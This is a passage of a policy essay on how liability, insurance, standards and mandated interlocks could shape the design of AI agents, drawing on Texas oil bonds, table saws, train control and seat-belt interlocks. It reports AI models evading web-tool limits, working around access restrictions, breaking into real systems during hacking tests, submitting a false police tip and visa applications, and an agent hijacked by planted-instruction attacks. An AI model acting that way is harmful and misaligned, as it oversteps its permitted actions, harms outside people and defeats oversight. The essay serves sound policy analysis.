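These are the banks' terms, so they don't prevent a customer from suing the agent's developer, but they do remove the easiest source of compensation. A customer who can't recover the money from the bank has to turn to the developer, whose own terms may cap what it owes. If both contracts are enforceable, the customer bears the loss, despite having had no part in designing the agent or the bank's systems.

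The banks' terms may not always be enforceable. US law limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it. Courts will have to decide how that exception applies to an agent that followed a stranger's instructions.

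The banks have also limited outside agents, letting them see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan told Fortune that it blocks agents it detects using customers' login details, though it supports customer-authorised data sharing through approved services. Bank of America is keeping its restrictions until it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

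This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of paying leads companies to adopt interlocks, even before courts have settled the rules. But those companies are the banks. Meta's agent Muse can read balances and investments through a service called Plaid, but the banks refuse to let agents move money, no matter how well Meta designed its own. Besides protecting customers, the banks have a profit motive for blocking outside agents, which they have told regulators could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. A company that chooses interlocks to suit itself may block useful payments along with dangerous ones.

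### Near-miss damages and directors' own money

Weil's proposal would spread the cost of a catastrophe across near misses by awarding punitive damages for each one. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has $5 billion and couldn't pay for a $200 billion disaster. But if 100 near misses happened for every disaster, each would add $2 billion to the damages, and the developer could pay for two of them. That would give it a much stronger reason to take care. The proposal wouldn't solve the problem of a start-up that can't pay even ordinary damages, and it depends on near misses coming to light.

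Making directors pay personally addresses a different weakness, which is that the people who run a company usually keep their own money when it goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy courts protect oil executives from the cost of cleaning up old wells, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death*. Personal liability would give directors less reason to take risks with a failing company, but companies commonly buy insurance for their directors, which would remove much of the threat unless the law prohibited such insurance. Directors who faced the full threat might reject limits that were too loose, but they might also refuse to release useful agents.

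### What an insurance requirement did in Texas

A government can instead require companies to show in advance that someone will pay for any harm they cause. The best evidence on this comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), which used state records to study Texas oil and gas producers. Drilling can pollute water, and a well needs plugging when it runs dry. Small producers could avoid paying for cleanup and plugging by going bankrupt, leaving the state with "orphan" wells that had no solvent owner.

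In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to post a bond or buy equivalent cover. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when they had to comply. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* compares the output, in the same month, of companies that already had to comply and companies that did not yet have to.

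The rule drove many small producers out of business. About 10% of companies would normally have left the industry that year, and the rule raised that share by five or six percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, up from 17% the year before, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

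The environmental results were large:

| Outcome | All companies | Smallest 80% of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease | Down 65% | Down 76% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down 25% | Down 33% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) | Down 69% | Not measured separately |

These figures come from comparisons over time, which are weaker evidence than the comparison between companies in the same month. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a control, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51%. Texas changed other oil rules in the same period, but most of those changes were procedural and seem unlikely to explain such large effects.

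Part of the improvement came from companies leaving the market rather than becoming safer. Insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, and the drillers with the worst records left, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains. A similar rule for agents might make the industry safer mainly by removing reckless start-ups, but it could also remove careful ones with no safety record for insurers to judge. In 2003, supporters of a Texas bill to ease the requirement complained that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the state legislature's House Research Organization.

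Financial cover also has to increase with the harm. A Texas company with 100 wells or more must post a $250,000 bond, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, while plugging a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. For a company with 100 wells, the bond would pay for about a tenth of the cost of plugging them all. By April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*.

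Producers can also pass their obligations to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue often move to companies with low revenue, and that transferred wells produce about as much as others but are less likely to be plugged. One reason for these transfers may be that small companies can run old wells more cheaply. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* describes another, liability shielding, in which a rich company sells a well to a poor one that may go bankrupt before paying to plug it. A developer could similarly move its riskiest agents into a thinly funded subsidiary. An insurance requirement for agents would therefore have to depend on the damage each agent could do, and still apply when the agent changed hands.

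Cash bonds would be a poor way to make developers bear the cost of the harm. If a developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, setting aside €500 million for the payments agent would cost €50 million annually, five times the harm the agent causes without any limits. Insurance pools the risk across many developers, so each pays an amount closer to the harm its own agents are expected to cause.

### Insurers as private regulators

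*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums that depend on safety standards and certification. Three of the seven contributors work for a Japanese insurance group, which would gain customers from such a law. If an insurer can see how a developer has designed its agent, a fair premium for the payments agent would be €10 million a year without limits and €4 million with basic limits. Even a developer with almost no assets would then spend €2 million on the limits to save €6 million on the premium.

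If the insurer can't tell the designs apart, it has to charge every developer the same, and a developer gains nothing from adopting the limits. The insurance requirement could then make designs less safe. A developer with €200 million would adopt the limits under strict liability to protect its own money, but might drop them once an insurer was paying for the accidents.

Insurers avoid this by inspecting what they cover and attaching conditions. An insurer might refuse to cover a payments agent unless a bank enforces a spending cap, or an agent that can delete files unless those files stay recoverable for 30 days. Every developer that needs the cover then has to install the interlock before anyone has been harmed. Liability has in effect led to an interlock mandate, set by an insurer instead of a legislature. The insurer can vary its conditions for each customer and revise them at every renewal,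 which a legislature can't easily do. It also has a financial reason to set suitable conditions, because it pays for claims that stricter conditions would have prevented and loses customers if it demands too much.

A few companies have started to work this way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance cover for agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard includes safeguards against unsafe tool calls. This comes close to requiring an interlock, but a developer might satisfy it with a classifier instead of a fixed limit.

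Many established insurers have moved towards refusing to insure the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion gives a developer no guidance about design. A deployer might respond by demanding a guarantee from the developer, but a small shop is more likely to go without cover, perhaps without realising it.

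Insurers have reason to be cautious because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Weil and colleagues note that many businesses will probably build their agents on a handful of models, so a single model's failure could affect all of them. Insurers handle house fires well because fires in different towns rarely happen at the same time. They also have decades of records on fires but very few on agents, so premiums for agents are partly guesses.

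Insurance also leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. An insurer pays only successful claims, so it has no financial reason to require limits that prevent losses no one traces or claims. Nor does it have a financial reason to prevent losses above the amount it covers. Suppose a payments agent could cause €2 billion of harm, but its insurer covers only the first €500 million. Human sign-off would cost €5 million a year more than the basic limits and prevent €6 million of expected harm, so it is worth having, but it would save the insurer only €1.5 million. The insurer would therefore require only the basic limits, and a developer with few assets of its own would have no reason to add sign-off.

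## Who knows which limits an agent needs

An insurer has to know which limits work before it can demand them, and a legislature has to know before it can mandate interlocks. Under liability, officials can leave the choice of limits to the developer. Knowledge is the first of Shavell's four factors, and supporters of liability usually say it favours their approach. The incidents of 2026 weaken that claim, because developers had not noticed dangerous behaviour in their own records.

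### What a developer can see and what it misses

A developer can run its agent thousands of times, change one setting and run it again. Its logs include near misses that nobody outside the company would hear about. It can also count the customers who switch a limit off, which helps it judge the limit's drawbacks. Anthropic tested its own product and found that a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. A regulator would have struggled to run the same study.

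But a log helps only if someone searches the right part of it. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for signs that Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, and had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company identified this set in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as severe.

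All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. A developer that believes its test is cut off from the internet will see no reason to pay for another barrier, even if it would be liable for all the harm.

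On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own web tool. They had also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including the false murder tip to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a tip form. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia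 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

A test model also sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The police treated the tip as spam, and the State Department processed none of the applications.

Whoever wrote those instructions had to foresee each harmful action, and missed one. A block on network access would have prevented the tip and the visa applications even if nobody had foreseen them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. So when nobody can predict what an agent will do, a broad limit on what it can reach may require less knowledge than a list of forbidden actions. This supports a mandate, at least for tests. The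 case is weaker for agents sold to do research or shopping on the web, because the same block would make them useless.

### What officials and courts know

Government testers can be surprised too. The UK AI Security Institute switched off Claude Mythos 5's usual cyber safeguards and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice for hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed its practice. It is one of the most experienced government testers of AI, so a new regulator would probably not have foreseen the problem either.

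Ramakrishnan argues that developers know far more about frontier models than regulators, courts and even academic researchers do. Many of the leading independent testing organisations only partly solve this problem. Former employees of the large developers founded and largely staff them, and some of those people probably still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also need the developers' cooperation to access models. An injured person may therefore struggle to find an expert willing to testify against a developer, and a regulator may struggle to hire one.

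A court knows which accident happened, so it can examine a single design and how it failed, while a regulator has to think about every design and failure in advance. But hindsight makes risks look more obvious than they were, so a court may find a developer careless for missing one that nobody had thought of.

Regulators have an advantage because they can compare companies. Between January and August 2026, models attacked or affected real systems during hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment, Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and the institute had left the connection open on purpose. Each organisation could have treated its own case as a local mistake. A regulator that saw all three would have had good reason to suspect weak containment across the industry and to require better containment before the next test.

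### How liability can discourage testing

Liability may also leave developers knowing less, because it gives them an incentive to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan warns that victims can use a company's test records to prove causation and to seek punitive damages. The company can also use those records to show that it took care, which gives it some reason to test. Makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods have the same incentive to avoid testing, but US regulators can require them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable pressure on AI developers.

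The strength of this effect depends on how much a finding changes what the developer expects to pay. Suppose a test costs *T* and has a probability *f* of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw costs *F* and reduces the expected harm from *H* to *H*′. If the developer never tests, it expects to pay a share *s*₀ of the harm. If it tests and keeps records, it expects to pay a share *s*₁. The test saves it money only if

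*f* × (*s*₀*H* − *F* − *s*₁*H*′) > *T*

For example, suppose a test costs €500,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a flaw that would cause €20 million of expected harm. Fixing the flaw costs €3 million and halves the harm, a net gain of €7 million. Society gains from the test, because a one in four chance of that gain is worth €1.75 million. But suppose also that victims can seldom prove what went wrong without the company's records, so a developer expects to pay for 60% of the harm if it tests and only 20% if it doesn't. The developer is then better off not testing, because an undiscovered flaw would cost it €4 million, while finding and fixing the flaw would cost it €9 million, made up of €3 million for the fix and €6 million for the remaining harm.

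The developer would run the test only if it expected to pay for more than 55% of the harm if it had not tested. The EU's new presumptions of defect raise that expected share for a developer with few records. Ramakrishnan suggests that US legislatures consider the more direct measure of imposing extra damages on a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident.

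Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. A strictly liable developer would also have more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm, because that evidence alone could decide the case. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the logs may contain evidence that a criminal used it for an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, the criminal's use will be much harder for victims to prove, although the model will also be easier to misuse. Under negligence, the risk that a jury might call publication careless gives the developer a reason not to publish that strict liability would remove.

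Ramakrishnan doesn't measure how much testing developers have skipped because of liability. Anthropic's disclosures are some evidence against the strongest version of the argument. The company searched for incidents that outsiders had not traced to it and reported them while its main rival was facing lawsuits over a similar problem, though it may have feared that somebody else would find them first.

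Research on data breaches supports a more moderate version of this argument. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and technical investigators for "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023). They found that lawyers preparing for possible lawsuits often told investigators not to write reports or recommend improvements, in case victims obtained the documents. The companies still investigated their breaches, but their own engineers learned less from them. Interviews cannot show how many later breaches this caused. The finding is still worrying for AI agents, because a developer needs to learn from each incident before releasing the next version.

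### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also produce information. In "An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules" (2022), Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence does this better than strict liability. Under strict liability, victims' lawyers can stop once they have shown that the product caused the injury. To win a negligence case, they also have to find out what the company knew and which precautions it considered, so they have reason to demand internal documents and question employees. What they uncover may damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. This theory of incentives doesn't establish how often lawsuits reveal something that would otherwise have stayed secret.

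In "The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process" (2016), Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that lawyers for injured people had played a direct, investigatory part in starting car recalls. He argues that US law encourages this by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, a test that usually requires victims to hire an engineer to examine the design. The study supports the claim that lawsuits can expose dangerous designs already in use. But it can't measure how many defects went unrecorded because manufacturers feared lawsuits, so it doesn't show whether liability increases or reduces knowledge of defects overall.

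An agent's failure can also be harder to investigate than a car's. A crashed car usually still exists, and thousands of others share its design. But a developer may replace an agent's model several times before a case reaches court, so an engineer could examine the failure only if the developer had kept the old version and its logs. Many cases end in private arbitration or in settlements that keep the documents secret.

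Early lawsuits over chatbots suggest that victims will at least look for evidence of carelessness. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides, alleging that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week before releasing a model. In one case, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan expects victims to keep investigating even if courts let them reach a jury without specific evidence of carelessness, because such evidence can raise the damages. He accepts that his proposal might bring out somewhat fewer facts, but objects to making an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

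Fear of liability can discourage a developer from looking for dangers before release, while a lawsuit makes other people look for them after an accident. The discouragement matters more for the design of an agent's first version, because the facts from a lawsuit can improve only later versions. Those facts can, however, help every company that reads the judgment.

### Standards that arrive after the agents

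Regulators often rely on technical standards to fill gaps in their own knowledge. The EU AI Act's design duties are very general, and "harmonised" standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. The standards are written by committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies that will have to follow them. This gives officials access to developers' knowledge, but also gives developers influence over how strict the standards are.

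In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including permission to skip a final vote, and that month the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment. The EU later postponed the duties themselves.

When the Commission requested the standards, it had older systems in mind, and no leading developer sold an agent that could operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic released one in October 2024 and OpenAI did in January 2025, both before the original deadline for the standards.

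The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began working on agents later. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, including how to restrict and monitor what they can access. In February, it announced an initiative on voluntary standards for agents. Even if Congress passed the Stop Rogue AI Act, NIST would have another year to publish the standards the act requires.

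Some standards last longer than others. A requirement that an agent be unable to change its own spending limit will make as much sense for the next model as for this one. A standard for testing whether a model resists planted instructions may be out of date as soon as someone invents a better attack. Standards bodies could therefore publish the stable requirements first, instead of waiting until they agree on everything.

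### How the wording changes who has to know what

How much lawmakers need to know about agents depends heavily on how they word the rule. The table compares four ways of regulating payments:

| Wording | What lawmakers must know | What the developer must know | How an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named device: "The agent must ask for confirmation before every payment" | That confirmation works and will keep working | How to display a request | Sees whether the request appears |
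| Function: "No payment above the account holder's limit goes through unless the holder approves it through a channel the agent cannot use" | Which action is dangerous | How to build a limit the agent cannot evade | Tries to make payments above the limit |
| Performance target: "No more than one payment in 100,000 may be unauthorised" | Which failure rate is worth the cost of achieving it | How often the agent fails and how to improve it | Measures failures in realistic tests |
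| General duty: "The remaining risk must be acceptable" | Very little | Nearly everything | Judges the whole design, much as a court does under negligence |

The first wording is the easiest to enforce and the most likely to fail. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so a developer could comply fully and still provide little protection. The developer would also have no legal reason to look for a better safeguard.

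A performance target leaves the method to the developer, who could use a classifier, a payment cap or both, but it is difficult to check that the agent meets the target. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a target *t*, an inspector needs about 3/*t* tests without a failure, or roughly 300,000 tests for a target of one in 100,000.

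Software can run that many tests, but the result applies only to payments and attacks like those tested. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's centre was then called, reported on an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. After specialists developed new attacks, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The agent hadn't changed, so it might have passed a fixed target before the new attacks were developed and failed it badly afterwards. An inspector would have to keep inventing attacks as skilfully as criminals do, which would take much of the expertise that the performance target was supposed to make unnecessary.

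A target based on the number of failures also treats a €20 mistake and a €2 million mistake alike. Lawmakers could limit the total loss instead, but a developer would probably meet that target with a spending cap, which a functional rule could require directly.

Functional rules therefore require the least knowledge when the action is as easy to identify as a payment. For cases like the deleted branches, lawmakers would have to choose between a general duty and liability, and either would leave the developer to work out the right limit.

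### Incident reports and outside audits

After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not say in its statement how it would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

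Faster reporting would have made little difference to the visa applications. Anthropic told the State Department about them on 8 October, about two weeks after finding them in late September, but the first had gone unnoticed since May. A California law in force since January 2026 doesn't address late discovery, because the 15 days it gives large developers to report a critical incident start when they discover it. It also defines such incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false police tip would not count. A duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise developers that monitor less will have less to report.

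A regulator could use reports to see which limits fail most often and require better ones. A published report also makes similar accidents easier to foresee, which matters in a negligence case. After July 2026, no developer can plausibly argue that an agent's escape from a hacking test was unforeseeable.

Whether these reports should be confidential is harder to settle. Developers will report more openly if nobody can use the reports against them. US pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Confidential reports from AI developers could give a regulator most of what it needs to write a mandate, but they would leave victims without the information they need to sue. A legislature could keep reports of near misses confidential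 and require developers to notify anyone an agent has harmed. That would preserve claims for compensation, though Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on near misses becoming public.

Independent audits can reveal what a developer has overlooked. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing material for METR's review of its break-ins. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and a developer with more to hide could refuse an audit. Besides compulsory checks, Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that cause harm without having hired credible outside auditors, so an audit would reduce a developer's legal risk.

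An auditor's findings depend on which records it can see. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in, and an auditor who received only the transcripts from that search would have missed it too. A law on audits would therefore have to let auditors search the logs themselves.

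## What changed the design of other dangerous products

AI agents are too new to show whether laws or lawsuits produce better limits, but older products have a longer record. In each of the six cases below, engineers had or soon developed a safeguard that could prevent serious accidents, and someone had to persuade manufacturers or users to accept it. The cases are American and mostly famous, so they aren't a fair sample. They leave out the many products whose makers fitted a guard before anyone sued or passed a law.

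### Table saws

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2023), the federal agency that regulates household products, estimated that US hospital emergency departments treated 30,100 injuries from contact with table saw blades in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. Including injuries treated elsewhere, it put the total at about 49,000 a year, 9% of them amputations, and the cost at almost $4 billion.

A voluntary industry standard has called for better blade guards since 2010, but the number of injuries hasn't fallen. Woodworkers take the guards off to see the blade or to make certain cuts. The manufacturers' trade group studied accidents on saws with the newer guards and found that more than half of the injured users had removed the guards.

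Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a device in 1999 that works without the user's cooperation. It sends a weak electrical signal through the saw's blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake that stops the blade almost instantly. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. Gass's company, SawStop, gave the commission data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which had ended in a severe injury.

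Gass began offering the brake to the large manufacturers in 2000. Ryobi had a preliminary licensing agreement by January 2002, but by June every manufacturer had backed out. Saws with the brake have been on sale since 2004, mainly from SawStop itself.

Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, injured his hand in 2005 on a $179 Ryobi saw without the brake. At the trial, Gass testified that the brake would have added less than $150 to the price. Ryobi argued that it would have made the saw heavier and more expensive, and got Gass to concede that wet wood could trigger it by mistake. The jury awarded $1.5 million, although it found Osorio 35% at fault. An appeal court upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011), leaving juries free to weigh the added cost against the danger.

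No major manufacturer had adopted SawStop's brake by the time of that ruling. In 2015, Bosch launched a rival device that drops the blade below the table. Fine Homebuilding, a trade magazine, reported that Bosch's work on it became known during the Osorio case, so the verdict may have sped up the launch but probably didn't prompt the project.

Fear of liability may have delayed the brake. SawStop sued the manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed to boycott it. According to a summary of the complaint in JD Supra, some companies worried that if only part of the industry adopted the brake, injured customers would have a stronger case against the rest. *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee and Wynn, 2018) describes a 2001 talk by a Black & Decker representative on how defence lawyers might keep evidence about SawStop out of court. SawStop's vice-president took this to mean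 that if nobody adopted the brake, the industry could argue that it wasn't viable.

The judges assumed SawStop's account was true only to decide the appeal, which SawStop lost because it had sued too late. So no court has decided whether a boycott took place. But the incentive exists either way, because the first company to adopt a safeguard gives victims evidence against all its competitors. Ramakrishnan proposes penalizing developers that omit a precaution a comparable developer uses, which could strengthen that incentive for AI companies.

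Patents are another explanation for the slow adoption. In 2017 SawStop won an order that kept Bosch's saw out of the United States. The two companies later reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed US sales, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*. In 2024 SawStop sued Felder, another company with a competing device. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) cited the suit as evidence that SawStop intended to act as a "gatekeeper".

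Gass and his colleagues had asked the commission for a mandate in 2003. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule specified a result instead of a device, requiring that the saw cut no deeper than 3.5 mm into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that approached the blade at one metre per second. Deeper cuts are more likely to need surgery. The commission estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, even though it expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%.

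ENR reports that SawStop promised to give up a key patent, which runs until 2033, if the rule became final. The commission instead dropped the rule in August 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) made the withdrawal formal on 29 September, 22 years after the original petition. SawStop's cheapest saw still costs about $900, while comparable saws without a brake cost $129 to $599.

The commission's figures give a rough idea of how much liability would have been enough to make manufacturers add the brake. Over the ten-year life of a small saw, the brake would prevent about $3,150 of harm. It would cost between $388 and $1,210, including replacement parts and the loss to people who could no longer afford a saw. A manufacturer would gain from adding the brake if it expected to pay for more than 12% to 38% of the harm, depending on the brake's cost. Most manufacturers presumably expected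 to pay less.

That calculation assumes that the newer guards do little good. A government study of injuries in 2017 suggested that they cut the risk to about a seventh, which would make the brake much less valuable. But the national totals show no such improvement. The figures also can't be used to separate the effect of weak liability from that of the patents.

Safety limits are easier to add to agents than to saws. A developer can add a payment cap to every copy of its agent in one update, while an old saw may stay in a workshop for 20 years. SawStop users can switch off the brake to cut wet wood or metal, but it comes back on the next time they start the saw. Developers could likewise let users turn off an agent's permission requests but restore them at the start of each session.

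### Train control

Positive train control is an interlock against mistakes by train crews. A computer in the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead. If the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast, the system slows or stops the train.

In 1969, a head-on train collision in Connecticut killed four people. The next year, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, asked the railway regulator to study whether it could require some form of automatic control. The board kept recommending such systems for almost four decades, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). The regulator preferred to encourage voluntary adoption, so it committed about $40 million to prototypes and other support, and wrote flexible rules for companies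 that wanted to try the technology. Several railways built systems that worked, but they considered a national network too expensive.

In September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, the United States enacted a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or certain toxic materials. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that the system could have prevented the crash.

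The deadline came before the technology was ready. Railways had to develop more than 20 major components and make the systems of 37 companies work together. By the end of 2012 they had spent $2.8 billion but had fully equipped fewer than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrades. Congress postponed the deadline, and at the end of 2020 the regulator announced that the system was running on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles. In the meantime, eight people died in Philadelphia in 2015 and three in Washington state in 2017 when trains derailed on curves where the system wasn't yet working.

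Railways also had limited liability. Since 1997, US law had capped passengers' claims at $200 million per accident. The Chatsworth victims had to share that amount, and the judge who divided it said it was too little. In 2015 Congress raised the cap to $295 million.

However, the cap doesn't explain why railways waited. The regulator expected the mandate to cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in benefits, discounted at 3% a year, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010). At 7%, the costs were $9.5 billion and the benefits $440 million. Even a railway that had to pay for every dollar of harm would have recovered only about a twentieth of the system's cost by installing it, so leaving it out would not have been negligent under the Hand test.

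The estimate of benefits might be too low. In 2004 the regulator found that train control could bring large public benefits, but only under assumptions it called highly controversial. The safety benefits were small because train accidents killed only about ten people a year between 2003 and 2012. About 95% of rail deaths involve trespassers or accidents at road crossings, which the system isn't designed to prevent.

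The mandate therefore succeeded where decades of advice had failed, but it probably made railways buy an interlock that cost far more than the harm it prevented. Many of those costs were for radios, trackside equipment and work on locomotives. A developer can isolate a test environment for much less than it costs to equip a railway, so the ratio of 20 to one is a poor guide for software.

The law's timing is more relevant to agents. Lawmakers acted quickly after a disaster and set a deadline for a system that nobody had finished building. A developer facing a similar deadline could at least release a simple interlock and improve it later through updates. Regulators can also relax mandates. From the 1920s, US regulators ordered railways to install earlier automatic controls on many lines, but they let the companies remove much of this equipment when it became hard to afford.

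### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The seat-belt interlock spread quickly through new American cars, but Congress soon turned against it. In the early 1970s most cars had seat belts, but most drivers didn't wear them. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required manufacturers of 1974 models to install either automatic restraints, such as airbags, or an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Nearly all chose the interlock.

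Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, observed drivers on the road and reported in 1975 that 59% wore their seat belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in cars that had only a buzzer and a warning light. The interlock seems to have roughly doubled belt use, although Robertson's observations covered only its early months.

The other 41% had found a way around it. Some drivers unbuckled once the engine was running, and others disconnected the wiring. The interlock also annoyed people who had done nothing wrong, because the sensor in the passenger seat responded to a dog or a heavy bag of groceries as it did to a person. In October 1974, about 14 months after the requirement began, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress relaxed the law in 2012 to let manufacturers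 use interlocks to meet safety standards, but NHTSA still can't require one that keeps a car from starting.

Seat belt use was about 14% in the early 1980s. It rose after states began to fine unbelted drivers, starting with New York in 1984, and is now about 91%. Attitudes to safety also changed over those 40 years, so the rise doesn't prove that fines work better than interlocks. Nobody knows whether more drivers would have accepted the interlock with a better sensor, or whether more would have learned to disconnect it.

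A software developer could have fixed the sensor's mistakes within weeks. Car manufacturers in 1974 had to change the wiring, and owners who had already disconnected the interlock had no reason to let a mechanic restore it. But people can share instructions for bypassing software much faster than they could for cars. Users of AI agents already switch off permission requests when the requests interrupt them too often.

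The politics of regulating other dangerous products may apply to AI agents better than the engineering does. A mandate that inconveniences millions of people gives them a common complaint, while most of the people whose lives it saves never learn that it saved them. If a legislature required agents to ask permission for every purchase, voters might demand that the rule be repealed, which could make lawmakers reluctant to require even less intrusive limits.

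### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car, controls its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must stay ready to take over. Tesla said in its manual that the steering feature was meant for motorways and similar roads with controlled access, but for years the software let drivers use it on many other roads, including some with junctions and cross traffic.

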